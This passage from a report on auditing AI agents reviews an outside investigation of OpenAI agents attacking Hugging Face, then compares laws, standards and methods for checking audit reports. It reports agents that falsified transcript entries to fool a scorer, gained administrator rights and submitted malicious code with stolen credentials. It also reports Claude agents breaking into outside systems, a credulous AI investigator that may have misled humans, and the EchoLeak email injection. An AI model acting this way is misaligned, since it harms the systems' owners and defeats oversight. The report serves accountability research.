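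The records were also less reliable because the agents had falsified some of them. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were all small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the scorer they expected, not human readers. Larger or more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect, and the investigators say they may have missed some.

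Agents may also have changed the message board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator rights on computers that ran the package store. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly, because every attempt they saw failed, but their transcripts don't cover the week before the copy.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. These estimates are among the best-tested parts of the report. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, which agreed well with the estimates. The investigators note that the test overrepresents stretches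 with many known times, and that elsewhere an estimate could be wrong by hours. Readers can therefore trust the order of the main events, but the estimates may not show which of two agents had an idea first.

### An AI reader from the company under investigation

The investigators could not have read over a thousand enormous transcripts in six days. They delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Mother Jones reports that one investigator semi-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation".

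Wijk and colleagues describe several of its failures:

- While preparing an early chart, Sol overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- It reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- Its early search for deception missed the falsified transcript entries, which the investigators found only through follow-up work.
- It wrote a misleading account of an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

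The investigators asked a second AI reader to review the last case. It replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Both readers had adopted the attackers' point of view, which the investigators say Sol often did. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that Sol was "very credulous". The report's stories may therefore be too favourable to the agents, or make their coordination look more impressive than it was.

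METR had reason to expect this. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had found that agents have significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts, and that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

More worryingly, Sol may have deliberately misled the investigators. Instances of the same model had just cooperated with other agents in work they knew was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation might have made Sol more inclined to join in. The investigators noticed no lying, but write that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt, the Redwood author, had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks this will probably change with future models.

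This is an honest account of the uncertainty, but it doesn't tell readers how large the errors might be. The investigators give no detection rate for any of the twelve searches. Having people label even fifty randomly chosen passages per search would have shown whether Sol was missing a tenth or half of the relevant behaviour, provided it was reasonably common. The figure of 700 attackers has no error range. But the investigators sensibly present the 96 falsified transcripts as a minimum, because they know of a case the search missed.

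They could also have had a model from another developer reread part of the material. It would probably have made different mistakes and been less biased towards the agents under investigation. OpenAI might well have refused to send its secret transcripts to a rival, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own computers.

### Questions left for someone else

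The investigators are frank about what they don't know, but they never set out a review entry point, although several of their open questions could easily become one. The records in this table are suggestions, not ones that the report names:

| Open question | What the investigators found | A record that might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did a large fraction of the agents stop at about 01:30 on 12 July? | They suspect that an outside process killed them, but did not examine the ends of the transcripts | OpenAI's logs of when its systems started and stopped each run |
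| Did agents alter the board before OpenAI copied it? | Unlikely, but they cannot rule it out | Backups of the package store, and transcripts from 14 to 20 July |
| Did training make the agents follow one another's instructions? | An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases | The training tasks and the rewards for completing them |

OpenAI was the obvious party to answer these questions, because it probably holds most of these records and was still running its own investigation. But the report doesn't assign the questions to OpenAI, so nobody can later say that OpenAI failed to answer them. The question about training was outside the agreed scope, but the report could still have said who should answer it.

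### Were the terms too restrictive?

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure matters more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. His criticism carries some weight because Redwood supplied one of the investigators. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. She sees no reason why AI companies can't allow the same.

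The terms also fell short of what METR had asked for. The Decoder reports that in July METR proposed that outside investigators be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case, the investigators could do neither with the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either.

The report, written before this criticism, contains a partial reply. Wijk and colleagues stress that OpenAI let them return twice, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and made staff available during a busy period. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent". In a footnote, they say they were conscious that AI companies might stop inviting outsiders in if the experience went badly for OpenAI. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

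That footnote is unusually candid, and it gives a regulator a reason to want a second source. Even an unpaid investigator has an incentive to soften their findings if they need the company's goodwill for the next investigation.

The restriction on scope limited the report's usefulness the most. OpenAI relaxed the time limit when the investigators showed that they needed more data, and the investigators could warn readers about redactions, but they had no comparable remedy for the excluded events. Readers can learn a great deal from the report about how 1,200 agents organised themselves. However accurate it is, though, they can learn almost nothing from it about whether OpenAI has regained control of its systems, which a legislator may need to know.

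### OpenAI's own report

On the same day, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report with a plan to strengthen its security and its response to incidents. According to The Indian Express, the report covers the whole two months of the incident but in less depth than the outside investigation. OpenAI says in the report that no group of AI agents is known to have mounted an unauthorised attack before.

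The two reports complement each other, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigators' work and the investigators depended on OpenAI's records. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. For May, most of June and everything after 13 July, readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of what its agents did inside its systems.

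Hugging Face's account is more independent, because the company kept its own records of the attack. The company reports that it cut off the agents on 13 July. The transcripts support this, since some of the remaining agents noted around that time that their credentials had stopped working.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR is also investigating a set of incidents at Anthropic, under broader terms. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test sessions for similar behaviour. Anthropic says it began reading transcripts on 23 July and the next day identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. It notified those organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything.

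In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of test sessions that its first review had missed (The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). The figure of 141,006 was only the number of sessions reviewed. Without an independent count of all the sessions, nobody could tell from it that some were missing.

| Term | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic investigation |
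|---|---|---|
| Length | Six days on site | Eight weeks at first, with an extension possible if both sides agree |
| Period | Fixed by OpenAI, 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | The investigators spoke to nine researchers in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |

Access to transcripts from before and after the incidents matters most, because it lets METR ask whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, a question that was out of scope at OpenAI. The employees' permission to share confidential information could also help METR learn about records it would not have known to request.

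METR does not appear to have published its findings on the Anthropic incidents yet. Its list of updates had no report on them as of 23 November 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face report, which METR did publish. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November, unless the two sides extended them.

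METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents. This report's disclosure about redactions is much less reassuring than the one in the Hugging Face report. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions removed some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster.

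## What do laws, standards and proposed templates already require?

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the Hugging Face investigation. Many other auditors will also have to negotiate what their reports contain, because AI laws cover keeping logs and hiring auditors in more detail than what the auditor must write. The most detailed rules for the report come from a standard for accountants, while proposals for agents focus on which records to keep.

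### The EU AI Act

Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Zhao reports that, as amended in July 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or the product it is part of, and the refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

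**Article 12** requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". It specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where the log must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it states only what the logs are for, such as identifying risks. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An operator could have the required logs and still be unable to show that a person approved a payment.

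**Article 14** requires that the humans overseeing a system in use be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. It does not require auditors to refer unresolved cases to anyone. Zhao adds that a log of confirmations can't show that an overseer understood the system or was aware of automation bias.

**Article 73** requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects evidence that an engineer might otherwise destroy by fixing the fault. But the duty begins only when someone notices serious harm, so it wouldn't cover a £165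 refund that a supervisor approved 18 minutes late.

The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. Its third draft, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), calls for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and a root cause analysis, as does the final code, published in July 2025. Ezell and colleagues complain that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. A provider could therefore submit a plausible account that never refers to the logs.

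### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits do not become compulsory until 1 January 2028.

The audits concern catastrophic risk, which is quite different from a refund claim. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes a law that requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing this risk, including risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition of catastrophic risk with a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The independent auditor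 checks the developer's compliance, so most businesses that only use an agent will never receive such an audit.

The law may still matter for agents, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal use at OpenAI. An auditor could ask whether a developer like OpenAI had followed its own framework when it ran such agents. According to LegiScan, the Act also has rules on access, reporting, retention and publication of the results. These rules are useful for any audit, because a developer that controls all four could keep an unwelcome finding from readers.

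New York's RAISE Act also binds large developers, from 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups it with California's transparency law and parts of the EU AI Act as laws that generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, for example through transparency and incident reports. Neither New York's law nor California's requires the annual independent audit that Illinois does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

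Two California bills introduced in 2025 mainly address who checks AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. A register could help a customer find a competent auditor, but it would not by itself make the auditor's report sufficient.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies also signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), so a company that signed it and then published a two-line audit report would face no legal penalty under it.

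### What an assurance report has to contain

ISAE 3000, the international standard from which Zhao adapted the idea of an auditable claim, has a list of required contents for the report itself. It binds practitioners who say they follow it, and the current version has applied to reports dated since 15 December 2015. No law makes an auditor of AI agents use it, but nothing in the standard limits it to human work. Its main elements fit the refund audit well:

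| Element of the report | The refund audit (invented) |
|---|---|
| Subject matter | Every refund above £100 that the agent paid in June 2026 |
| Criteria | Version 4 of the refund policy, with the decision rule |
| Significant inherent limitations | No record can show whether a supervisor read the case before approving it |
| Responsibilities | The operator answers for the refunds and its claim about them, and the auditor for the conclusion |
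| Summary of the work performed | An AI reader screened 19,400 transcripts, and people read 1,000 |
| Conclusion | The records contradict the claim that a person approved every refund in time |

The standard separates inherent limitations from evidence that the auditor should have been able to get but couldn't. The 600 lost agent logs belong to the second group. If such a gap could be material, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one, much as in a financial audit. A report on an agent should make the same distinction. Otherwise, an operator could describe its own lost logs as an inherent limitation of the technology.

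ISAE 3000 also has two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state a positive conclusion, such as that the refunds complied with the policy in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports whether anything came to their attention that suggests otherwise. A limited-assurance conclusion resembles "We found no serious problems", the second line of the inadequate report invented earlier, but the standard requires the report to include the criteria and a summary of the work as well, and treats that summary as essential to understanding the conclusion.

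Materiality is the first of three features that carry over less well. With an estimated 275 violations among 20,000 refunds, or about 1.4%, a practitioner could judge that the refunds complied in all material respects. Under Zhao's rule, one violation contradicts a claim about every refund. Both conclusions could be correct, but a reader who saw only one would be badly misled. Zhao says that the method's verdicts are not assurance opinions.

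The second is evidence. An assurance report summarises the work, but the evidence for each conclusion normally stays in the practitioner's files. Readers accept this because the practitioner answers to a profession with rules on ethics, independence and quality control. Auditors of AI agents don't yet have such a settled profession, so their readers have more reason to want a reference to the evidence for each finding.

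Completeness is also harder to establish for an agent's log than for financial accounts. Zhao notes that financial auditors can check the books against confirmations from third parties, but there is often no similar outside record to compare with an agent's log. An auditor could therefore follow the ISAE 3000 list in full and still be unable to tell whether the log was complete.

### Reports on incidents

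*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* has the most detailed proposal for the records behind a report. Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation and other industries that investigate accidents as chains of causes. They sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or a faulty harness.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings, such as an unclear request or a web page with malicious instructions.
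- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The framework produces hypotheses about the cause, and each kind of record helps to test some of them. For example, user prompts are evidence about contextual factors, and logs from the harness's components are evidence about system factors. The model's written reasoning can be evidence about all three, although Ezell and colleagues warn that it isn't always faithful.

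They distinguish between what an incident report should include and what the developer or the organisation deploying the agent should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Kind of record | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Every input and output of the model and the other components, with times and identifiers |
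| The system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training and design documents, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, permitted actions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For serious incidents, they also want investigators to have secure access to the same version of the system so they can rerun the incident.

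Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public notices described what happened but not why the assistant complied. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. The paper leaves both possibilities open and lists the logs, reasoning and change records that would help decide between them. An audit report could likewise give the possible explanations for each lead and list the evidence that would help decide between them.

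Full logs contain personal data and cost money to store, so the paper recommends a default retention period that developers extend when an investigation requires it. It cites Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. If the refund company deleted transcripts after 30 days, an auditor who arrived on 15 July would find nothing from the first half of June. An operator that plans an audit therefore needs a retention period longer than the gap between the first run and the audit. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer periods for agents in riskier settings, such as those that help with financial decisions or make purchases.

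METR's proposal of July 2026 is about a narrower class of incidents, in which an agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions. As The Decoder reports, METR wants companies to log these systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Its questions fall into two groups:

- **What the agent did.** Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active? How did the agent's reasoning develop? Did it deceive people or collude with other instances, and would it have done something worse in other circumstances?
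- **Why it did it.** Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? Did it emerge suddenly? Would the developer's planned remedies reliably deal with the cause?

A transcript can help with most of the first group but can't show what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose, so METR wants investigators to rerun the models in similar situations. It also wants them to interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes.

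The questions OpenAI agreed to in the Hugging Face case cover much of the first group but hardly any of the second. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. A narrow report is useful if it states which questions it leaves for later, as the Hugging Face report did.

### Describing which records exist

The Auditability Card, proposed by Nian and colleagues, is much shorter. It has six questions for anyone who builds or publishes an agent system, one for each of the five dimensions of their framework and a sixth about lost logs. Their example is a partly completed card for Aegis, the firewall that checks an agent's tool calls:

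| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their arguments, output, time and policy decision |
| Which phases does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Which policies can a machine check? | Configurable rules, with each decision stored beside the call |
| Who can be held responsible? | The immediate executor and session, but only part of the chain above them |
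| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| What happens if logs are missing? | Nothing built in, so the auditor depends on outside evidence |

Nian and colleagues want papers, benchmarks, agent frameworks and marketplaces for agent skills to publish such cards. They argue that a system's card may contain bad answers to the questions but shouldn't be able to contain ambiguous ones. A buyer who read the Aegis card would know before signing a contract that tracing an action back through several agents could fail.

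The card describes a system, though, not an audit. An auditor can learn from it that the log omits delegation, but not how many refunds this affected in June. It also has no fields for error rates or for the person who will decide open cases. Zhao's worksheet fills some of these gaps for a particular claim, with fields for the result, the next steps and who wrote each record. Zhao recommends publishing the card beside the claim.

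Standards for logs are still being developed. Zhao lists ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging that reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European standard awaiting approval. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, requires audit records of agents to be tamper-evident. Its seven minimum fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum while recording a refund without its amount, which an auditor needs to tell whether the £100 rule applies. OWASP, a software security group, does ask for such details in its guidance on agents.

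### The NIST drafts

The US standards agency NIST published two relevant drafts in the summer of 2026, both for voluntary use. The first, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has templates for describing datasets and models. It excludes whole AI systems because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practices for them less mature. This omission is serious for agents because the system around the model includes controls such as the approval step that decides whether a refund goes ahead. Zhao notes that the draft has no defined field for that step.

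The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected to the same exclusion. It argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group had found several research frameworks for documenting systems and wanted NIST to commit to future work on them.

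Even for models, the draft requires little. Its basic template has eight fields, and only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. A more detailed default profile recommends stating the objectives, findings and limitations of evaluations, and disclosing any performance limits that tests revealed and users might not expect. Estimates of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals, are optional, so a developer could follow the template and publish a score without its margin of error. Describing outside evaluations, including their scope and the access the evaluators had, is also optional.

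The second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), known as AI 200-2, does cover agents. NIST took comments on it until 6 October 2026. It describes a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment from its own objectives. Marks (2026) emphasises this flexibility in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. The method suits an organisation that wants to learn about its own agent, but two companies could follow it and produce reports that nobody can compare. A third draft, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, deals with benchmark tests of models and agents. None of the three drafts is a standard for reports on what an agent did in real use.

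### Should the contents be fixed?

Supporters of fixed templates want reports that readers can compare and regulators can enforce. In the refund audit, an operator could truthfully report "coverage" as 97% or 5%. If a template defined the term, the operator couldn't choose the flattering figure, and a customer could compare two agents without reading both appendices. Amironesei and Dunietz say that industry in particular told NIST that standard documentation would require less time and expertise from writers and readers. They add that mandatory fields give a claim of conformity a definite meaning, even in a voluntary standard, because anyone can check whether the fields are there.

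The main argument against strict rules is that nobody yet knows the right ones. In a 2025 outline for a standard on AI evaluation, NIST declined to prescribe particular methods because they were changing so quickly. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives whose members include many AI developers, welcomed that choice. Its support isn't surprising, since its members would have to follow any strict rules, but the argument is reasonable. For example, a rule that every figure must have a confidence interval would work for the refund sample, but about 700 agents influenced one another in the attack on Hugging Face, so an interval that treated them as independent would be more misleading than no interval.

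A report can also have every required heading but nothing useful under any of them. The format check that Brandes tested accepted a record whose main fields were blank. Longer templates don't solve this. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that detailed documents can overwhelm readers and are harder to keep up to date, though they think even superficial documentation might be better than none.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (September 2025) asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be required, recommended or suggested. The 2026 draft keeps the basic template loose and lets anyone write a stricter profile for a particular industry, level of risk or region. A profile can make an optional field compulsory but can't weaken a requirement. A regulator could use the same structure for agent audits, starting with a few fields and adding more for agents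 that handle money or medical records.

A template for agent audits should probably be strict about which questions a report answers, but not about the methods used to answer them. It could require every report to state how many runs occurred, how many a person read, how wrong the main figure could be and who will decide the open cases. The auditor could still choose a sampling method or an AI reader, and could answer "unknown" if they gave the reason. Such a rule would not become outdated when a new model appears, and a regulator could enforce it by checking that each question has an answer. A competent reader would still have to judge whether the answers are good.

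### The instruments compared

A dash means that none of the provisions described above asks for that content.

| Instrument | Does it bind, and from when? | Findings tied to evidence | What was not inspected | Uncertainty | Route to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Yes, for high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Event logs, but no findings | – | – | – |
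| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, same dates | – | – | – | Oversight during use, not review of audit cases |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, for high-risk systems | An investigation after the report | – | – | The report goes to a national authority |
| EU code of practice | Signing is voluntary | Chain of events and root cause | – | – | The report goes to the authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Access for auditors and retention of results | – | – | – |
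| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Developers' own disclosures and incident reports | – | – | – |
| White House accord | No | – | – | – | – |
| ISAE 3000 | Only practitioners who say they follow it | Criteria and a summary of the work, but no reference for each finding | A qualified conclusion, or none, if the gap matters enough | Inherent limitations and level of assurance | – |
| Ezell and colleagues' framework | No, a proposal | Redacted logs, exact versions and tool details | – | Causes treated as hypotheses to test | Investigators can request fuller records |
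| METR's questions | No, a proposal | Full transcripts and reruns | – | – | Independent researchers lead or review |
| Auditability Card | No, a proposal | Which actions the system records | Phases not covered, and what happens if logs are missing | – | – |
| NIST AI 300-1 | No, a draft | Evaluation methods and results, recommended | Limitations of evaluations, recommended | Confidence intervals, optional | – |
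| NIST AI 200-2 | No, a draft | Data from tests that the organisation designs | – | – | – |

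## How could a report be checked for sufficiency?

Checking the answers in a report can take minutes or years. For the refund audit, six checks are possible:

| Check | Rough time (invented) | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the form | Minutes | Missing fields, broken references, totals that don't add up | A false finding with a tidy reference |
| A person rereads 60 findings | 10 hours | Records that don't support the finding | Violations that the audit never found |
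| A stranger judges 60 cases without seeing the verdicts | 15 hours | Facts the auditor knew but left out | Records that are false |
| A second auditor repeats the work on 400 runs | 70 hours | Faulty searches and doubtful judgements | Mistakes that both auditors make |
| A tester plants 100 known cases | 100 hours | Violations and gaps that the audit misses | Kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant |
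| A regulator compares many reports with what later came to light | Years | Overconfident auditors | Errors in one particular report |

### What a program can check

A program can check that every required field has an entry, every reference resolves and the counts agree. It can also compare the list of cases without a verdict against the list of review entry points. Ma and colleagues used a program for the first two of these checks in the EAIR experiment.

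Suppose the refund auditor runs such a program on an early draft, which reports 184 violations.

| Mechanical check | Result for the draft (invented) |
|---|---|
| Every finding has all its reference fields | Pass |
| Every cited step exists and contains the quoted words | Pass |
| Flagged runs: 181 violations + 199 cleared + 20 undecidable = 400 | Pass |
| All runs: 400 flagged + 19,000 not flagged + 600 without a log = 20,000 | Pass |
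| Every case without a verdict has an entry point | Fail: 620 cases have no verdict, and the only entry point lists 20 |

The auditor wrote an entry point for the missing hour in the approval log but forgot to write one for the 600 lost agent logs. The program found this omission in seconds, and the auditor added a question for the engineers who run the harness.

The same program misses a false accusation. One of the 184 findings is that the agent paid £210 on order 8164 without approval. The auditor searched a complete approval log for the customer's number and found nothing. But the customer had two accounts, and a supervisor had approved the refund under the other one. Every reference resolves and every total agrees, so the program passes the finding. A person who reads the transcript notices the second account, so the final report has 183 violations.

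### Does a compulsory form improve reports?

Medicine has used reporting checklists for decades. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists what a paper on a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Papers in journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, five of them by a statistically significant margin. They were 81% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers had concealed the next patient's assignment.

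None of those 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the endorsing journals may have been better to begin with. Later randomised trials were less encouraging. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, researchers reminded the reviewers of some manuscripts about ten CONSORT items. The published papers reported 69.3% of the items adequately, against 66.6% without the reminder, and the interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to 8.0 percentage points. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) gave authors writing templates with the guideline items built in and found no reliable evidence of an improvement.

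Basic counts have also remained incomplete. *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* found that only 55.0% of the papers it reviewed gave the numbers of infants screened, eligible, assigned and included in the results, along with reasons for leaving out eligible infants. These counts correspond to the coverage figures in an agent audit.

A completed checklist can also be false. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually*, examined 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that require authors to submit a checklist. Six trials needed a special version, which none of their authors had used. Of the other six, only one paper contained everything marked as reported on its checklist. In another, the authors ticked the item on concealing assignments, but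 the paper said only that somebody had picked a card "blindly". Blanco and colleagues suspect that editors are falsely reassured by the mere presence of a completed checklist. Their sample is tiny, but *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found a similar problem. Of 250 animal studies from 2018, 18 were described by their authors as following the ARRIVE reporting guidelines, and none came close to full compliance.

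That paper also cites a more hopeful result. When ten Nature journals made a checklist compulsory, their reporting improved relative to similar journals, so a checklist may help if somebody enforces it. Blanco and colleagues suggest that authors give the section and paragraph where they report each item, which makes a false tick easier to notice. An agent auditor can similarly put a page reference next to each required field, but a person still has to check the page.

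### Rereading findings against their evidence

The person who rereads the findings should pick them at random, because an auditor who chose them might pick the strongest. If the person rereads 60 of the 183 refund findings and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than 7 of the 183 are wrong, assuming they recognise every error. They should also reread some cleared runs, since a sample of findings can't reveal a violation that the auditor wrongly cleared.

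The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, similarly reviews part of the work on a selection of each firm's audits. Its most serious category, Part I.A, is for audits in which the firm had not obtained sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) puts 3 of 64 audits in this category. In one of them, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices its client used to record some revenue, and Deloitte also used a sample that was too small. The inspectors had to understand the client's business to notice either fault.

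*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates from PCAOB inspections of the six largest US firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) covers audits of brokerage firms, where results are much worse. The UK's Financial Reporting Council grades audits on its own scale. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of the 116 audits inspected needed no more than limited improvements, and three needed significant ones.

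| Audits inspected | Number | Share that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| US, Big Four firms, 2025 | 256 | 8% lacked sufficient evidence |
| US, BDO | 29 | 34% lacked sufficient evidence |
| US, Grant Thornton | 27 | 33% lacked sufficient evidence |
| US, audits of brokerage firms, 2025 | Not given | 66% had faults |
| UK, six largest firms, 2025/26 | 103 | 17% needed more than limited improvements |
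| UK, other firms | 13 | 54% needed more than limited improvements |

These rates don't apply to audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. At Deloitte, they picked 48 of the 64 audits for their risk and 12 at random. All three deficient audits were among the 48. In the UK, however, the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the largest firms and found no significant difference in quality.

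A deficient audit can also reach the right conclusion. At the six largest US firms, about 40 of the 312 audits inspected lacked sufficient evidence, but the industry body CAQ (2026) counts only one restatement of accounts. The PCAOB says its inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they have only what the auditor kept and what the company published. Someone who reviews an agent audit from its file has the same difficulty.

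Even a trend in these rates is hard to interpret. The Big Four's rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the inspectors have become more lenient, since the Securities and Exchange Commission has cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The post puts the odds of the latest fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, but that figure doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, softer inspectors or a different choice of audits to inspect. The post acknowledges that any answer is speculative. A regulator that published pass rates for agent audits would have the same difficulty explaining a change unless it also had cases with known answers.

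### Asking a stranger for the verdict

In a reader test, someone unfamiliar with the audit receives the claim, the decision rule and the cited records, but not the verdicts, because a reader who knows what the auditor concluded may go along with it. For each case, the reader answers "violation", "complied" or "undecidable" and names the record that decided it. The cases should include all three verdicts, or the reader could score well by always answering "violation".

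A disagreement often means that the auditor relied on something the report doesn't mention. Suppose the approval log used Coordinated Universal Time and the payment ledger used British Summer Time, an hour ahead. The refund for order 7730 was approved about 18 minutes after it was paid, but the recorded times would put the approval about 42 minutes before the payment. A stranger who didn't know that the time zones differed would conclude that the refund complied. The auditor's verdict would be right, but the report would be insufficient until it explained the difference.

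If the stranger agrees on every case, the report explains its verdicts well. The AI reader could still have missed 95 violations, because the stranger sees only the cases the auditor included.

### Repeating part of the audit

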